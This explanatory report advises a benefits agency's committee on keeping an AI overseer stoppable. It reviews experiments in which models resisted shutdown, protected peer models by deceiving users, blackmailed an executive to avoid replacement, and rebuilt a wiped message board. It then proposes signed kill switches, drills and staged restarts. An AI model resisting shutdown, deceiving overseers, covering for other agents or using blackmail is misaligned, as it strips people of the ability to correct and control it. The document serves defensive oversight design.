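Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

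Clear instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models either by explaining how to comply or by explaining that the shutdown was to replace the model with a more capable system.

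These results suggest that many of the models were following an instruction to finish the task rather than trying to preserve themselves. That is only partly reassuring, because the committee will also give its overseer tasks to finish. Perez reports that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the researchers moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, so an operator would naturally put such a rule there.

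*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports later experiments that tested whether models protect each other. They covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one of these experiments, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another model. Nobody told the models to protect each other. They knew only that the other model existed and how it had behaved towards them.

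All eight models sometimes deceived their users or interfered with a shutdown to protect themselves or another model. The highest rate of protecting another model in any condition was 99%. The models were more protective of a model that had been cooperative, but they also protected models they recognised as uncooperative. They protected themselves more strongly when another model was present. The researchers' possible explanations include patterns learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm others, and "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

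Whatever the cause, this matters for an overseer that reads the same agents' work for months, because the overseer might leave out a violation if reporting it would lead the agency to switch an agent off. The committee could test for this by giving the overseer identical records and changing only the stated consequence of a violation. If the overseer flags 45 of 50 planted violations when the consequence is a warning but only 30 when it is a shutdown, the committee should stop telling it what will happen to the agent.

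The main objection to these experiments is that the situations are artificial. Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Perez adds that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody has measured how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

The results depend on how much pressure a scenario puts on the model. Perez cites an Anthropic study in which leading models blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs after learning that a simulated company planned to replace them. In a different benchmark, built from realistic and harmless-looking situations, the rate of misconduct was 15.8% when the motive was resisting shutdown and 26.0% when it was saving effort. The benefits committee should probably worry more about an overseer that skims the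 records to save effort than about one that resists being shut down.

But 15.8% is still high for a system with power over payments. Some evidence also comes from outside staged tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount a UN panel's finding about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. After OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using and wiped their message board, agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. This shows that activity can resume after engineers believe they have ended it, though it wasn't shutdown resistance in the strict sense, because nobody had asked these agents to shut down.

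*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to make shutdown tests more realistic by building them from recordings of agents' runs. The committee could ask independent testers to build such tests from recordings of the overseer's own runs. They should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because the models named in the Palisade and peer-preservation studies are all older than GPT-6 Astra.

### A switch that doesn't need the overseer's cooperation

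Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic's published rules and Microsoft AI's draft code both prohibit models from ever resisting shutdown. The committee should want such a rule but not depend on it.

Perez explains that the overseer model can act only through ordinary software, so the audit office can stop it by revoking that software's credentials or cutting its connection. The committee's keys should therefore control the overseer's access to the logs and the reporting channel, as well as any ability it has to hold payments. The keys should work on a separate computer that the overseer cannot reach.

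The switch also has to verify who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because it mistook a stranger for its owner. If the overseer obeyed any message that seemed to come from the chair, somebody at the agency could turn it off by impersonating her. Ordinary software should check a digital signature from each key holder before carrying out the order.

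With these measures in place, a read-only overseer can resist being switched off only by persuading people not to do it. It could exaggerate a threat in its reports while the committee is considering a shutdown. The committee should therefore base that decision on evidence from other sources, such as the treasury's payment list and the audit office's tests.

### When nobody dares to use the switch

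A working off switch is useless if the agency can't operate without the overseer. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control away "one delegation at a time". At the benefits agency, managers might first cut the internal audit team because the overseer finds more violations. They might then drop the second signature on large payments because the overseer checks them anyway. Each decision would save money, but after enough of them, switching off the overseer would leave the agency with almost no checks.

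Dependence on the overseer also means officials have to be surer of a fault before they switch it off. Suppose a faulty overseer would cause 10 million in damage, and switching it off would cost 1 million in delays and extra work. Switching it off is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. If greater dependence raises that cost to 8 million, the chance has to exceed 80%, and by the time officials are that sure, the fault may have done most of its damage.

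The committee can limit that disruption by deciding which work must continue while the overseer is off. If an officer completes 20 tasks a day, the 400 officers still at the agency can handle 8,000, or 8% of what the agents do. If the safe state keeps existing awards going and leaves only 12,000 urgent tasks a day, the agency needs 600 officers. The committee could require the agency to keep that many and regularly give them real cases so they stay in practice. The fixed rules that compare payments with the landlord register should also run separately from the overseer.

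People may not stop a system even when stopping it would do little harm. According to a project that Perez cites, pilots who should abandon an unstable landing approach do so only about 3% of the time. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign worked, but they suggest that installing a button isn't enough.

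Officials who switch off the overseer in good faith should also be protected from punishment, even if it turns out to have been working properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same protection on Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

### Shutdown drills

Regular drills would test both the switch and the people who use it. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September just when the company needed it, and the benefits agency would rather discover such a failure on a quiet Tuesday. Without warning, the audit office could ask the key holders to stop the overseer and then check:

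- how long it took from the order to the last action the overseer completed;
- whether the overseer's credentials still worked anywhere;
- whether the model company's bill showed any calls after the stop;
- whether the agents went into their safe state and what they did with scheduled payments;
- whether officers could process the urgent claims that day.

The audit office should publish the results, including the date and the names of the key holders. One successful drill proves little, because even after 12 monthly drills without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22%, by the same calculation that applies to clean samples of runs. Lowering that figure to 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, or a little over a year of weekly drills. The agency could run most of these on a copy of the system and do the full version only a few days a year.

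A drill also has to include the restart, which Perez says current rules almost entirely neglect. Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a needless stop delays some claims, while a premature restart puts a faulty overseer back in charge. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in stages, after training a new safeguard against the problem the US government had cited. The committee could likewise bring the overseer back with read-only access and let it work through the runs it missed. Staff could then compare a sample of its findings with the treasury's list before both parties agree to return any power to hold payments.
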